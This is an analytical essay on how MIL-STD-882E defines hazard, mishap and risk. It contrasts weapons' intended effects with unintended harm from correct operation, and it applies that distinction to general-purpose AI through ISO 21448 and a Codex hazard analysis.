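# Mishap and intended effect in MIL-STD-882E, and harm from AI that works as designed

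## What MIL-STD-882E means by a hazard, a mishap and a risk

MIL-STD-882E is the United States military's standard for system safety, the engineering discipline that finds hazards in a system and brings their risk to an accepted level. The standard dates back to 1969, and the letter E marks its fifth revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which covers hardware and software from first design to disposal.

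Many of these systems are weapons. A howitzer, a large gun that fires explosive shells over long distances, is meant to kill people and destroy things. Anyone writing safety rules for a howitzer has to decide which deaths count against its safety and which are its purpose. The answer in MIL-STD-882E, so far as there is one, is in a few definitions, mainly those of hazard, mishap and risk.

### Who has to follow it

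The Department of Defense approved MIL-STD-882E for use by every military department and defense agency. A private company usually becomes bound by the standard when it wins a contract whose solicitation requires it. Within the department, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defense systems, requires the lead systems engineer of an acquisition program to use the 882E method for risks to safety, health and the environment. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, lists no replacement for that instruction.

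Much of the standard is optional. It describes twenty-five tasks, from drawing up a program plan to classifying explosives, and each binds a contractor only if the contract specifies it. But the definitions and general requirements apply whenever a contract requires the standard, even if it specifies no tasks.

The 2012 edition has 49 of these mandatory definitions, up from 14 in the previous edition. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing to industry on the new definitions, Rodriguez (2012) explained that the drafters made them compulsory because the department and its contractors needed one vocabulary, so that a risk report would mean the same thing to the engineer who wrote it and the official who had to sign it. The working group took a long time to agree on the wording, and Rodriguez counted hazard, mishap and risk among the terms critical to reaching consensus. That is a reason to take single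 words in the text seriously, though a text negotiated by a committee can still contain inconsistencies.

The department amended the standard in September 2023. The main addition concerns civilian harm. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as the current one. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but nobody had yet decided whether to issue a further revision, 882F.

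### The definitions

The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that results in death, injury, work-related illness, loss of or damage to property, or damage to the environment.

Under 882E, a hazard is a condition that exists before any harmful event and may never lead to one. A live shell whose fuze can fire too early is a hazard while it sits in the rack. If the shell explodes early, the explosion is the mishap, though people often call such an event a hazard. The standard's term for whatever sets off the fuze, perhaps a manufacturing defect or stray electromagnetic energy, is "causal factor". The distinction is useful because engineers can look for hazards during design, years before there is any mishap to investigate.

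A mishap is an "event or series of events resulting in unintentional death" or in any of the other harms on the same list. The definition makes sense only if "unintentional" applies to the whole list, although the word appears only before "death." Otherwise, deliberately destroying an enemy truck with a shell would be a mishap, since the definition does not specify whose property counts. A second sentence extends the term to "negative environmental impacts from planned events."

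In the standard's definitions, "unplanned" describes the event that a hazard could lead to, while "unintentional" describes the harm that a mishap causes. Most accidents involve both. When an ammunition store catches fire, for example, nobody planned the fire or wanted the casualties. But a planned event can also cause unintentional harm, as when engineers carry out a demolition as planned and break the windows of a nearby house. More rarely, an unplanned event can cause intended harm, as when a shell bursts too early and happens to kill an enemy soldier underneath.

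The text does not clearly separate the two ideas either. The definition of a hazard refers to an unplanned event or series of events, then adds "(i.e. mishap)". Read strictly, that makes every mishap an unplanned event. The definition of a mishap has no such condition, and its second sentence includes one kind of harm from planned events.

According to Rodriguez, the drafters put "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard "to emphasize that typically mishaps are not planned events." The word "typically" suggests that "unplanned" describes the usual case more than it sets a requirement, but briefing slides are terse, and Rodriguez did not explain how to treat a mishap that was planned. Rodriguez gave a narrower purpose for the sentence about planned events. It let environmental specialists use the same risk method for damage from routine activity, such as residue that ordinary test firings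 might leave in the soil. The definition has no similar sentence about people injured by planned events.

The definition of safety doesn't include the words "unplanned" or "unintentional." It begins "Freedom from conditions that can cause death" and goes on to list other harms. Taken literally, it means that a working howitzer could never be safe, because howitzers are designed to cause death. Engineers avoid this problem by pursuing the goal in the definition of system safety, which is "acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability," along with time and cost. Risk is defined as a "combination of the severity of the mishap and the probability" that it will happen.

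In MIL-STD-882E, severity is the size of a mishap's possible consequences, and probability is the likelihood of a mishap. Even if an outcome kills many people, it has no severity, probability or risk in the standard's sense unless it is a mishap.

In the foreword, the department adds another qualifier when it commits itself to protecting its personnel from "accidental death" while carrying out its mission. The foreword is not one of the mandatory sections, so it is only evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

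MIL-STD-882E defines a safety-critical function as one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in a mishap" of one of the two worst severities. The mechanism that keeps a fuze from firing inside the gun is an obvious candidate. A function that hurts people only when it works properly does not fit this definition, but the standard as a whole is not limited to malfunction. Neither the definition of a hazard nor that of a mishap mentions failure, and the broader adjective "safety-critical" covers any condition, event, operation, process or item whose mishap could be that severe, whether or not anything has broken.

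### From a hazard to an accepted risk

The general requirements divide the work into eight elements, which engineers revisit as a design changes. A program begins by documenting its approach, which includes setting up a hazard tracking system to record each hazard, the mishap it could lead to, the risk, and every decision about it. The engineers then look for hazards in the hardware and software, the points where people handle the system, its intended use, and the setting where it will operate. They have to consider the public as well as the troops. They then assess the risk of each hazard.

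Next the engineers identify ways to reduce the risk, following a fixed order of preference. The best option is a design that removes the hazard. If they can't do that, they change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, then add engineered features such as interlocks, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the engineers should avoid relying on those alone for the two worst severities. The remaining elements are carrying out the chosen measures, verifying that they work, having the right official accept the risk that is left, and managing that risk for as long as the system is in service.

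To assess a risk, an engineer considers the harm the mishap could do to people and the environment, and the money it could cost. The most severe of these consequences determines which of four severity categories the engineer picks.

| Severity | People | Environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
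| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The engineer then picks a probability level from A to F. The mandatory text defines the levels in words. "Remote," for instance, means unlikely but possible during the life of an item. An appendix gives numbers as guidance, and a program that uses numbers has to document them. The severity and probability form a risk assessment code, such as 1D, and a matrix assigns each code a risk level.

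| Probability | Example range | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
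| E Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

An accident in California shows how the tables work. On October 18, 2025, Marines at Camp Pendleton fired howitzers over an interstate highway during an anniversary demonstration. *'One in a million' shrapnel rain fell on California highway* (Weber, 2026) reported that one shell exploded early, about 1,480 feet up, and that fragments hit two police vehicles. Nobody was hurt. According to Task & Purpose's *'One-in-a-million' malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode*, Marine Corps investigators traced the explosion to the shell's electronic fuze but could not establish why the fuze malfunctioned. The manufacturing standard for that fuze allows one defect in a million, and the model had malfunctioned only once before, in 2017.

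Unofficially, premature detonation would be severity 1, because a shell that bursts over people could kill them. The damage in October was slight, but severity depends on what a mishap could do. If one fuze in a million fires early, and every early burst counts as potentially fatal, the probability per shot is one in a million, which is the bottom of level D. That gives a code of 1D and a risk level of Serious.

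The risk rating depends on the exposure the engineer chooses, even when the hardware is nearly the same. The appendix allows the exposure to be a single firing, a year of service or the whole life of an item. Weber gives the plan for the day as 60 rounds. At one in a million per round, the chance of an early burst that day is about 6 in 100,000, which is still level D. If the engineer instead rates a gun over a life of 5,000 rounds, the chance of at least one early burst is about 5 in 1,000, which is level C, and the risk becomes High. A slightly better fuze, rated per shot, would drop to level E and a Medium risk.

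The risk level determines who can accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks require acceptance by the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and High risks by the acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally concur. These steps must happen before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the known hazard, so a system may need several acceptances, such as one before a test and another before it reaches the troops.

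Military organizations may also adapt the matrix with formal approval. The Air Force has done so for AEDC, one of its test centers. There, a risk that ranks as Serious in the standard is labeled Medium, and a group or division commander or director can approve it.

### One gun, four outcomes

Premature detonation is a comfortable case for these definitions, since nobody plans it and nobody wants the result. Other things that happen when a crew fires a howitzer are less comfortable. Take a single gun and four possible outcomes:

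- (a) The shell lands where the crew aimed it and kills its target.
- (b) The gun fires normally, and the noise of firing injures the crew's hearing.
- (c) The shell bursts in the barrel.
- (d) The shell lands exactly where the crew aimed it and kills civilians near the target.

Each of them involves death or injury, which are on the standard's list of harms. They differ in whether somebody planned the event, whether somebody intended the harm, and whether the equipment worked as specified.

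| Outcome | Planned event? | Intended harm? | Gun and shell performed as specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Target killed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Crew's hearing injured | Yes | No | Yes |
| (c) Burst in the barrel | No | No | No |
| (d) Civilians killed | Yes, as to the firing and the point of impact | No, though the commander may have foreseen it | Yes |

The answers differ in (b) and (d). In both, the crew carried out a planned event, the equipment worked, and people nobody meant to hurt were harmed. The 2023 amendment is also relevant to (d) because it added a definition of civilian harm to the standard, as Hales (2023) reported in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*.

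In the AI counterpart, a general-purpose model answers a user's question correctly and well, and someone comes to harm because the answer was good. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and has no single specified function.

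## The view that intended effects lie outside system safety

In outcome (a), the shell kills its target, which is the howitzer's purpose. One view of the standard's boundary places such a death outside system safety, because system safety is about accidents and other people decide whether an army should own the gun and whom it may shoot.

Nothing in the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E, including its mandatory sections, twenty-five tasks and two appendices, expressly excludes a weapon's effect on its target from system safety. The closest it comes is the word "accidental" in the foreword, which is not binding. Anyone who holds that intended effects lie outside system safety therefore has to infer the exclusion, and some of the inferences are much better than others.

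### The case from the text

Outcome (a) fails both of the standard's tests, "unplanned" and "unintentional", because the crew planned the event and meant to kill. In other cases the two tests give different answers, and a reader has to choose between them.

The Department of Defense's extra sentence about environmental harm from planned events also supports this view, because it would have been unnecessary if planned events already counted. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since committees sometimes spell out what a definition already covers, and this sentence was aimed at environmental specialists. The inference also excludes too much, because if planned events never produce mishaps, the crew's hearing loss in (b) is outside the standard along with the target's death. Yet contractors doing the health hazard analysis, one of the standard's optional tasks, have to estimate the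 noise and blast that crews will meet in ordinary use.

The definition of a system fits the view better. A system is an organization of equipment, people and services that performs a "designated function" with "specified results." For a howitzer, a destroyed target is a specified result. System safety seeks acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, so the engineer takes the gun's effectiveness as given. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), a guide for safety managers that accompanied the previous edition of the standard, has the same idea on its cover: "designing the safest possible systems consistent with mission requirements and cost effectiveness."

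Another textual argument is that the enemy is not among those the engineers have to protect. When they look for hazards, they must consider effects on personnel, infrastructure, defense systems, the public and the environment. For a test, the user representative who concurs in the higher risks comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed, and nobody has that role on behalf of the target. This may be the best of the textual arguments, because it excludes the target without excluding the crew. It also leaves room for the civilians in (d), who are members of the public, though the standard doesn't define "the public" in a way that settles whether it includes people in a war zone.

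The last argument rests on the standard's language of failure, which appears in the definition of a safety-critical function and elsewhere. In the functional hazard analysis, another optional task, contractors look for the consequences of "functional failure or malfunction, i.e. hazards." Similarly, the software testing it requires is meant to raise confidence that software will perform as specified. Someone who read only these passages would conclude that a hazard is a malfunction, and that nothing a system does correctly can be a hazard.

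That conclusion is hard to defend. The phrase from the functional analysis describes one optional kind of analysis, and it conflicts with the mandatory definition of a hazard, which doesn't mention failure. In the tasks for analyzing whole systems and their parts, the first area to consider is simply "performance," listed alongside areas such as functional failures, design defects and inadvertent functioning.

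The text therefore gives good support for excluding only the harm a weapon is supposed to do, and much weaker support for excluding everything a weapon does while working properly.

### What would follow if a hit counted

If an engineer did enter outcome (a) in the hazard tracking system, a less accurate gun could receive a lower risk rating. The severity is 1 because the possible consequence is death. If one aimed round in five kills somebody, the probability is level A, the code is 1A and the risk is High. If the gun is so inaccurate that only one round in 5,000 kills somebody, the probability drops to level D and the risk to Serious.

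If harm to the enemy counted as a mishap, the order of preference for reducing risk would have even stranger results. The engineer's best option would be to remove the hazard by designing a howitzer that can't hurt the enemy. If that proved impractical, the next best would be a howitzer that hurts the enemy less often. As long as the gun still worked, an acquisition executive would have to accept a High risk of harm to the enemy.

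Khlaaf and West (2025) write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on AI in defense, that military testers assess whether a new technology can prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the laws of war. An engineer can pursue both aims only if "casualties" excludes the adversaries, because no design can both minimize and maximize harm to the same people.

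On this view, the target's death is important but falls outside system safety. Lawyers review whether a weapon is lawful before the military acquires it, and commanders answer for their choice of targets. The Department of Defense's web page on system safety describes the engineers' job as dealing with hazards that contribute to mishaps. That job is the same when the system is a weapon, and the services also hold joint safety reviews for weapons.

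However, the argument from absurdity gives no reason to leave out (b) or (d). Reducing the crew's hearing loss or the number of civilians a howitzer kills wouldn't defeat the weapon's purpose.

### How the department counts mishaps

The Department of Defense comes closest to expressly excluding intended effects in *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction that governs the response to mishaps. MIL-STD-882E cites this instruction, and program offices must supply hazard analyses when investigators examine the two most serious classes of mishap.

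Under the instruction, officials decide whether a mishap has occurred by asking whether an event resulted in death, injury, illness or property damage, and whether that outcome was intended. If the outcome was intended, there was no mishap, so (a) is not one. The hearing loss in (b) and the burst barrel in (c) are mishaps because nobody intended either.

The civilians in (d) are harder to classify. Their deaths were not intended, so a mishap occurred according to the two questions. But the instruction's glossary defines a mishap as an "unplanned event," and the crew planned to fire that shell at that spot. The same gap between event and outcome appears throughout MIL-STD-882E. The Air Force doesn't seem to consider this a problem. Its web page *Mishap Investigation Process* describes a mishap as any "unintended occurrence" that causes harm, then gives the glossary's "unplanned event" as the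 formal definition a few lines below.

After officials conclude that a mishap occurred, they check it against a table of 21 exemptions. The Department of Defense exempts injury and damage caused by direct enemy action, unless friendly fire is suspected. It also exempts harm from murder, sabotage, terrorism and other crimes. Damage to the department's own equipment is exempt if it was "intentional or expected" during authorized testing or combat training, as when a missile destroys an old vehicle on a range. The table has no matching exemption for expected injuries to people.

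The entries for murder and sabotage are puzzling. A murderer intends the outcome, so if anybody's intention were enough to answer the second question, murder would already be excluded and wouldn't need an entry in the table. Perhaps the entry is redundant. Or perhaps "intended" means intended by the department, in which case harm that an outsider intends counts as a mishap unless it is exempted. The instruction is unclear about whose intention counts. This matters for AI because the person who intends the harm is often not the one who built or deployed the system.

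The department's instruction still covers friendly fire. A crew may hit exactly what it aimed at, with a gun that works perfectly, and learn afterwards that the people it hit were on its own side. Even then, the department requires notification within 48 hours, a safety investigation and a legal investigation. The instruction's scope therefore does not depend on whether the equipment failed.

The department's rules for investigators suggest why it separates intended from unintended harm. The stated purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent mishaps, and in certain cases investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality to find the causes quickly. Different people run a separate legal investigation, which gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline. If safety investigators find that a crime helped cause the mishap, they suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the authority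 that convened the investigation, which then decides whether the safety investigation will continue. These arrangements suit harm that everyone involved wants to avoid next time. They would be a poor fit for a killing that somebody ordered, especially since the investigation would aim to prevent the next successful attack.

The instruction is good evidence of how the department uses the word "mishap," but it can't settle what MIL-STD-882E means, because its definitions are for its own purposes. For instance, its most serious class starts at $2 million of damage, while the standard's worst severity starts at $10 million. If the two documents conflict, the standard prevails.

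### Accident and misuse in AI

People who work on AI risk divide harm in a similar way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior arising from poor design. Deliberate abuse of AI was a separate subject. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that risks are commonly split into accidents and misuse, and argued that this split leaves out a third source of harm, which they called structural. AI can change people's incentives in ways that lead to harm even when nobody abuses a system and no system goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a later version of this scheme, with categories for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

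Someone who thinks intended effects lie outside system safety can readily accept this division, in which safety engineers handle malfunctions, while security staff, the police and legislators handle malicious use. On this view, if a general-purpose model gives a correct and helpful answer to a user who wants to poison somebody, the model has no engineering fault, and the poisoning is a crime.

The howitzer is an imperfect comparison for AI misuse. The gun crew is carrying out the purpose of the institution that bought the gun, whereas the poisoner is defeating the purpose of the company that built the model, which has probably forbidden that use. A stolen howitzer is a closer military parallel, and the department's mishap rules have an exemption for criminal acts. Misuse of a working system causes harm that one party intends and another tries to prevent, so the harm is not quite an intended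 effect. The division between mishaps and intended effects also has no obvious place for a correct answer that harms somebody although neither the developer nor the user meant any harm.

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, have made the fullest case for keeping the engineering sense of "safety" separate from the newer ones. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or hazardous way. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now apply the word to alignment, the effort to steer models toward human goals, and to tests for dangerous capabilities. They argue that both concern what a system is for or what somebody might do with it, whereas safety risks are harms and failures that arise "in an attempt to meet a system intent, and not the intent itself." They regard misuse as a real but old problem, familiar from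 nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and don't count it among the hazards or failure modes that safety engineers traditionally analyze.

Khlaaf and West worry mainly about approval. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies have borrowed the term for arguments that a model will not, for example, cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West object that these arguments specify neither a setting nor an acceptable level of risk. An official who has to sign off on the risk of a military system may recognize the term and assume that the usual evidence supports it.

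Khlaaf and West also think the new usage crowds out older and better methods. Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use, chose to test general capabilities instead of building on existing safety practice. The department then moved on to a unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and West argue that scores on general tests don't show whether a model is fit for a particular military job, just as a general test of vehicles wouldn't show whether a particular aircraft is fit to fly.

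The third loss is political. Khlaaf and West quote a speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They reply that engineers developed safety methods to make things like power plants reliable. They argue that once "safety" suggests speculation about rogue machines, politicians can dismiss it without noticing that they are also dismissing these methods.

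The point about approval is plausible, and it matters because the standard is meant to put a properly described risk in front of the right official. But Khlaaf and West say only that this can happen, and they name no official whom the vocabulary has misled. The political point is weaker, because politicians who want to build faster have reasons to dismiss safety whatever the word means.

Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2025 they described the dangerous capabilities of AI models as speculative, and models have become far more capable since. This does not weaken their argument about definitions, because a capability can be real without being a hazard in the engineering sense.

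Khlaaf and West also don't draw the boundary quite where this view requires. Their remark about intent comes from a discussion of whether average human performance is a fair standard for AI, which has little to do with weapons. Later they write that safety covers hazardous effects "including due to the system intent itself." Taken alone, that would make even the death of a target a safety matter. The two statements can be reconciled if engineers take a system's purpose as given and remain responsible for the harmful side effects of pursuing it. On that reading, system safety excludes (a) but not (b), which is the narrow exclusion again. They cite MIL-STD-882 as an example of established practice but don't discuss its definitions of hazard and mishap, so applying their argument to those definitions is an inference.

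### Who covers the other side

The main objection to this view is that assigning harms to different professions doesn't prevent them. Suppose a safety team finds that a model gives unusually good advice on poisons. The team decides, correctly on this view, that the danger is misuse, and stops working on it. If nobody else addresses the danger, the model could still help someone poison a person.

When a weapon causes harm that system safety excludes, someone else usually examines it, such as lawyers or commanders. Under the Department of Defense's mishap instruction, evidence of a crime goes to criminal investigators, and an injury on duty still goes into the records that federal workplace rules require, even if the mishap is exempt. The department can define a mishap narrowly because other people are responsible for the harm it excludes.

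General-purpose AI has much less of this, as Khlaaf and West acknowledge. They say that no legislature or international body has settled how much risk from AI the public should bear, so the companies that build the models decide. Some legislatures have since begun to define reportable AI incidents in their own terms, but reporting an incident is different from deciding beforehand what risk is tolerable.

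The reply is that the solution to a missing institution is to create one, not to redefine "hazard." Khlaaf and West want governments to convene bodies that include civil society, legislatures and the judiciary, and to have them set the limits. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the quantitative study of risk and held that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Choosing which uses of a model society should tolerate, and how much harm to accept from them, is that kind of decision. Engineers have no special authority to make it, and their tables of severity and probability have no entry for a harm's purpose.

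This seems right about who should decide, but it is less satisfactory about what to do in the meantime. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades, while companies release new models every few months. Until the new body exists, safety teams have nobody to pass these problems to.

Even if this reply is right, engineers still need to study intended effects. Khlaaf and West accept that systematic safety methods can be useful in testing capabilities, and one of their examples is a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models that Khlaaf co-wrote. A lawyer who reviews a new shell needs the engineers' figures for how far its fragments fly. Whoever judges the misuse of AI models will need comparable figures, and the people already testing the models are best placed to produce them.

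## The view that unintended harm from correct operation is a mishap

On a second view of the boundary, "unintentional" describes the harm, so a planned event that goes perfectly is still a mishap if it hurts people whom nobody meant to hurt. The central case is outcome (b), since a howitzer crew can lose part of its hearing in a year when every round fires as it should. The standard would not cover that hearing loss if a mishap always involved a malfunction or an unplanned event. Harm to the civilians in (d) also counts as a mishap on this view, but the target's death in (a) does not, because the crew meant to cause it.

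### Noise and blast from normal firing

When a program documents its approach to safety, it must identify the requirements that apply to its system. The standard's mandatory text gives examples, including "occupational and community noise standards," which limit the sound of equipment in ordinary use. One example in a list is weak evidence, but Task 207, the optional health hazard analysis, provides much more.

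For this task, the department defines a health hazard as a condition "inherent to the operation, maintenance, storage, transport, use of materiel," or to its disposal, that can harm people through physiological stress. The definition doesn't contain "unplanned" or "unintentional," and a condition inherent to operating a gun is there every time the gun works. Contractors have to assess these exposures, most of which occur in normal use:

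| Exposure | What the analysis has to cover |
|---|---|
| Noise | Main sources, intensity, frequency bands and how often the noise occurs |
| Blast | Likely pressure changes, how fast they arrive and how often |
| Vibration and motion | Movement likely to cause muscle and joint disorders, disorientation or motion sickness |
| Hazardous materials | Identity, quantity and rate of use of each material, and the waste it produces |
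| Radiation | Every radio and laser transmitter, with its hazard distances, and every ionizing source |
| Workload | Lifting, posture, repeated movements and mental demands |

Contractors calculate noise, blast and vibration before the design is final, then measure them on prototypes. If the calculated levels exceed military limits, contractors have to analyze the exposure further and look for other equipment or processes. They also estimate how many people the system will expose over its life.

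The noise limits apply to normal operation too. *Noise Limits for Warfighting* (2016), from the industrial hygienists' association AIHA, gives them as 85 decibels for steady noise and 140 for the peak of an impulse such as a gunshot. In its *Health Hazard Assessment (HHA)*, the Army's public health center (APHC) asks for steady noise to be measured at the ear, in every occupied position and "each normal operating mode."

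In Task 208, the functional hazard analysis, contractors instead examine what happens if a system loses a function, performs it badly, or performs it at the wrong time or out of sequence. They would find the burst barrel in (c) this way, but not the crew's hearing loss, which involves no failed function. The department introduced Task 208 in 2012, but the contents list of the older *MIL-STD-882C* already has a health hazard assessment as Task 207, so hazards without failure are not a recent addition.

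Even if Task 207 has its own definition of a health hazard and borrows only the standard's method, contractors still have to give each health hazard a severity, a probability and a risk assessment code, using the process in the mandatory text. Only a mishap can have these ratings, so if hearing loss from normal firing weren't a mishap, its code would describe nothing. The definition of a mishap also covers occupational illness, which people often get from routine exposure.

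What counts as a mishap doesn't depend on which discipline manages the hazard, because the department wants occupational health professionals to use the same method as system safety staff. This answers another objection, that hearing belongs to occupational health and the department doesn't intend to make system safety staff responsible for hazards that other disciplines manage.

The word "unplanned" in the definition of a hazard is a harder problem for this view. The best reply is probably that the gun crew planned only to fire, so going deaf was itself an unplanned event. This stretches the meaning of "unplanned" and relies on a distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it, since armies know that guns damage hearing.

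Still, the standard's ratings make sense for (b), though not for (a). Unofficially, permanent partial hearing loss is severity 2. If it happens often during the life of a gun, the probability is level A and the risk is High. The engineer's best option is a design that keeps the noise away from the crew, and earplugs are the last resort.

### Cars that meet their specifications and crash

Car engineers faced a similar question as they automated more of driving. ISO 26262, their standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour." A note reproduced on a Korean glossary page, *ISO 26262 용어*, limits this definition to the standard's own scope and gives "potential source of harm" as the general one. An older edition of the standard, in the text from BSI, the British standards body, expressly excludes "nominal performance"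 and includes adaptive cruise control among its examples.

The international standards body ISO filled the gap with ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its drafters explain that the older standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a car deviate from it. ISO (2022) kept the older definition of a hazard but replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous," so a hazard is now a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level." This definition is rather circular. The standard is more informative about the causes it covers, which are gaps in a specification and limits on what the technology can do.

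One of ISO's examples is adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification for the distance to the car in front. Suppose the specification requires a one-second gap and limits braking to 5 meters per second squared (these numbers are invented). At 30 meters per second, about 67 miles per hour, the gap is 30 meters. If the car in front brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it stops in 56 meters, so the following car has 86 meters to stop. It needs 90, even if it reacts instantly. Unless the driver takes over, the cars collide even though every sensor, computer and brake has met its specification.

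ISO acknowledges that one could call such a gap in the specification a systematic fault, meaning a flaw in the design rather than a broken part. Someone who wants to limit hazards to malfunctions could then count the gap as a malfunction. But "malfunction" would then include doing exactly what the specification requires, so the limit would not exclude much.

ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that needs supervision, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A draft listed by GlobalSpec gave the example of using a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. A driver who does this probably wants to rest, not to hurt anybody, so the resulting crash would be unintentional harm in the sense of MIL-STD-882E, which is broader than ISO 21448 here. ISO 21448 also leaves eye damage from a lidar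 beam, the closest parallel to the gun crew's hearing loss, to other safety standards.

This shows that other engineers found malfunction too narrow a basis for safety, but not what the Department of Defense meant in 2012. The factors ISO lists as reasons are, in its words, particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO started work on a revised edition in July 2026.

### A hazard analysis for a model that writes code

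*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied military hazard analysis to Codex, an early language model for writing computer code. The paper never formally defines "hazard," so readers have to infer the term's meaning from the examples.

Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing what Codex could do, because nobody knew enough about the capacities of language models or the ways they fail. Engineers who assess an ordinary system usually know both. Codex gave encouraging results on problems with two or three related variables, struggled with four or more, and failed at every task that required coordinating several processes at once. The researchers used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

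They then rewrote the severity categories, because they thought the usual ones didn't fit the harms that language models cause:

| Severity | Harm to people | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm"; also loss of the system | Irreversible and significant |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people | Reversible and significant |
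| 3 Major | Injury, or serious errors affecting a few people | Reversible and moderate |
| 4 Minor | Injury or serious errors without long-term harm | Minimal |

"Direct harm" is a very broad category that includes psychological injury, denial of important services, violations of human rights and damage to democratic institutions, as well as death. The likelihood levels, A to E, are based on MIL-STD-882E but mostly have no numbers because there was too little data. A hazard coded 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B or 3A is unacceptable and requires operations to stop. Upper management decides on codes such as 1D and 2C, and less serious codes are acceptable, some with a management review and some without.

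In one sample hazard, somebody uses Codex to help build an aerospace or weapons system. The trigger is a request for which Codex "successfully synthesizes some aspects of functionality," and the effect is death or harm to civilians and military personnel, so the harm comes from the model's success. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 1E, treating the harm as unlikely only because Codex couldn't yet write code beyond narrow tasks. The proposed controls, such as limits on how much a user can request, lower the rating to 3E. It isn't obvious why these controls would make the harm less severe instead of less likely.

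Several other harms on the list can also occur without a malfunction. Codex could make disinformation and surveillance cheaper, displace programmers, concentrate power among those with access, and use a lot of energy. A good model could also lead programmers to check its work less carefully. Other harms on the list, such as insecure code and solutions that only look correct, require something to go wrong.

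Some harms that AI causes without malfunctioning would not be mishaps under MIL-STD-882E. Programmers may lose their jobs without anyone intending it, but unemployment isn't on the standard's list of harms. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore made two separate changes, counting harm from correct operation and lengthening the list of harms. The view in this section requires only the first. Energy use is the easiest case for this view, because the standard expressly includes environmental damage from planned events.

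*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a follow-up for the security firm Trail of Bits, recommended MIL-STD-882E as a basis for assessing AI. Methods for hardware assume that parts fail at random, whereas software failures come from the design. Khlaaf defined hazards as "conditions that can result in a system producing harm or undesirable effects," which doesn't require an unplanned event. Khlaaf also traced safety concerns to harms posed by "a system meeting its specifications." This is close to the view that unintended harm from correct operation is a mishap, though Khlaaf didn't derive it from the military definition of a mishap.

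Khlaaf also criticized the 2022 method, because it was unclear how to apply it to a model with many uses. The proposed solution comes from automated driving, where engineers specify the conditions in which a system should work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf wanted a separate assessment for each intended use, covering:

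- the application,
- the people involved,
- the part of the system through which harm could arise,
- protected characteristics such as race, and
- the assets at stake.

One sample entry, rated 2B, is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin. Estimating the probabilities in such ratings was outside the paper's scope.

This proposal matters for the view because nobody can say that a system operated correctly without knowing what it was supposed to do. A general-purpose model has no specification until someone chooses a use for it. The problem remained in 2025, when Khlaaf and West objected to AI safety arguments that specified no setting at all.

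### Systems that don't work

People who worry about hazards from capable models assume that the models work, and they can overlook models that don't. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI, as well as its promoters, too readily assume that it works.

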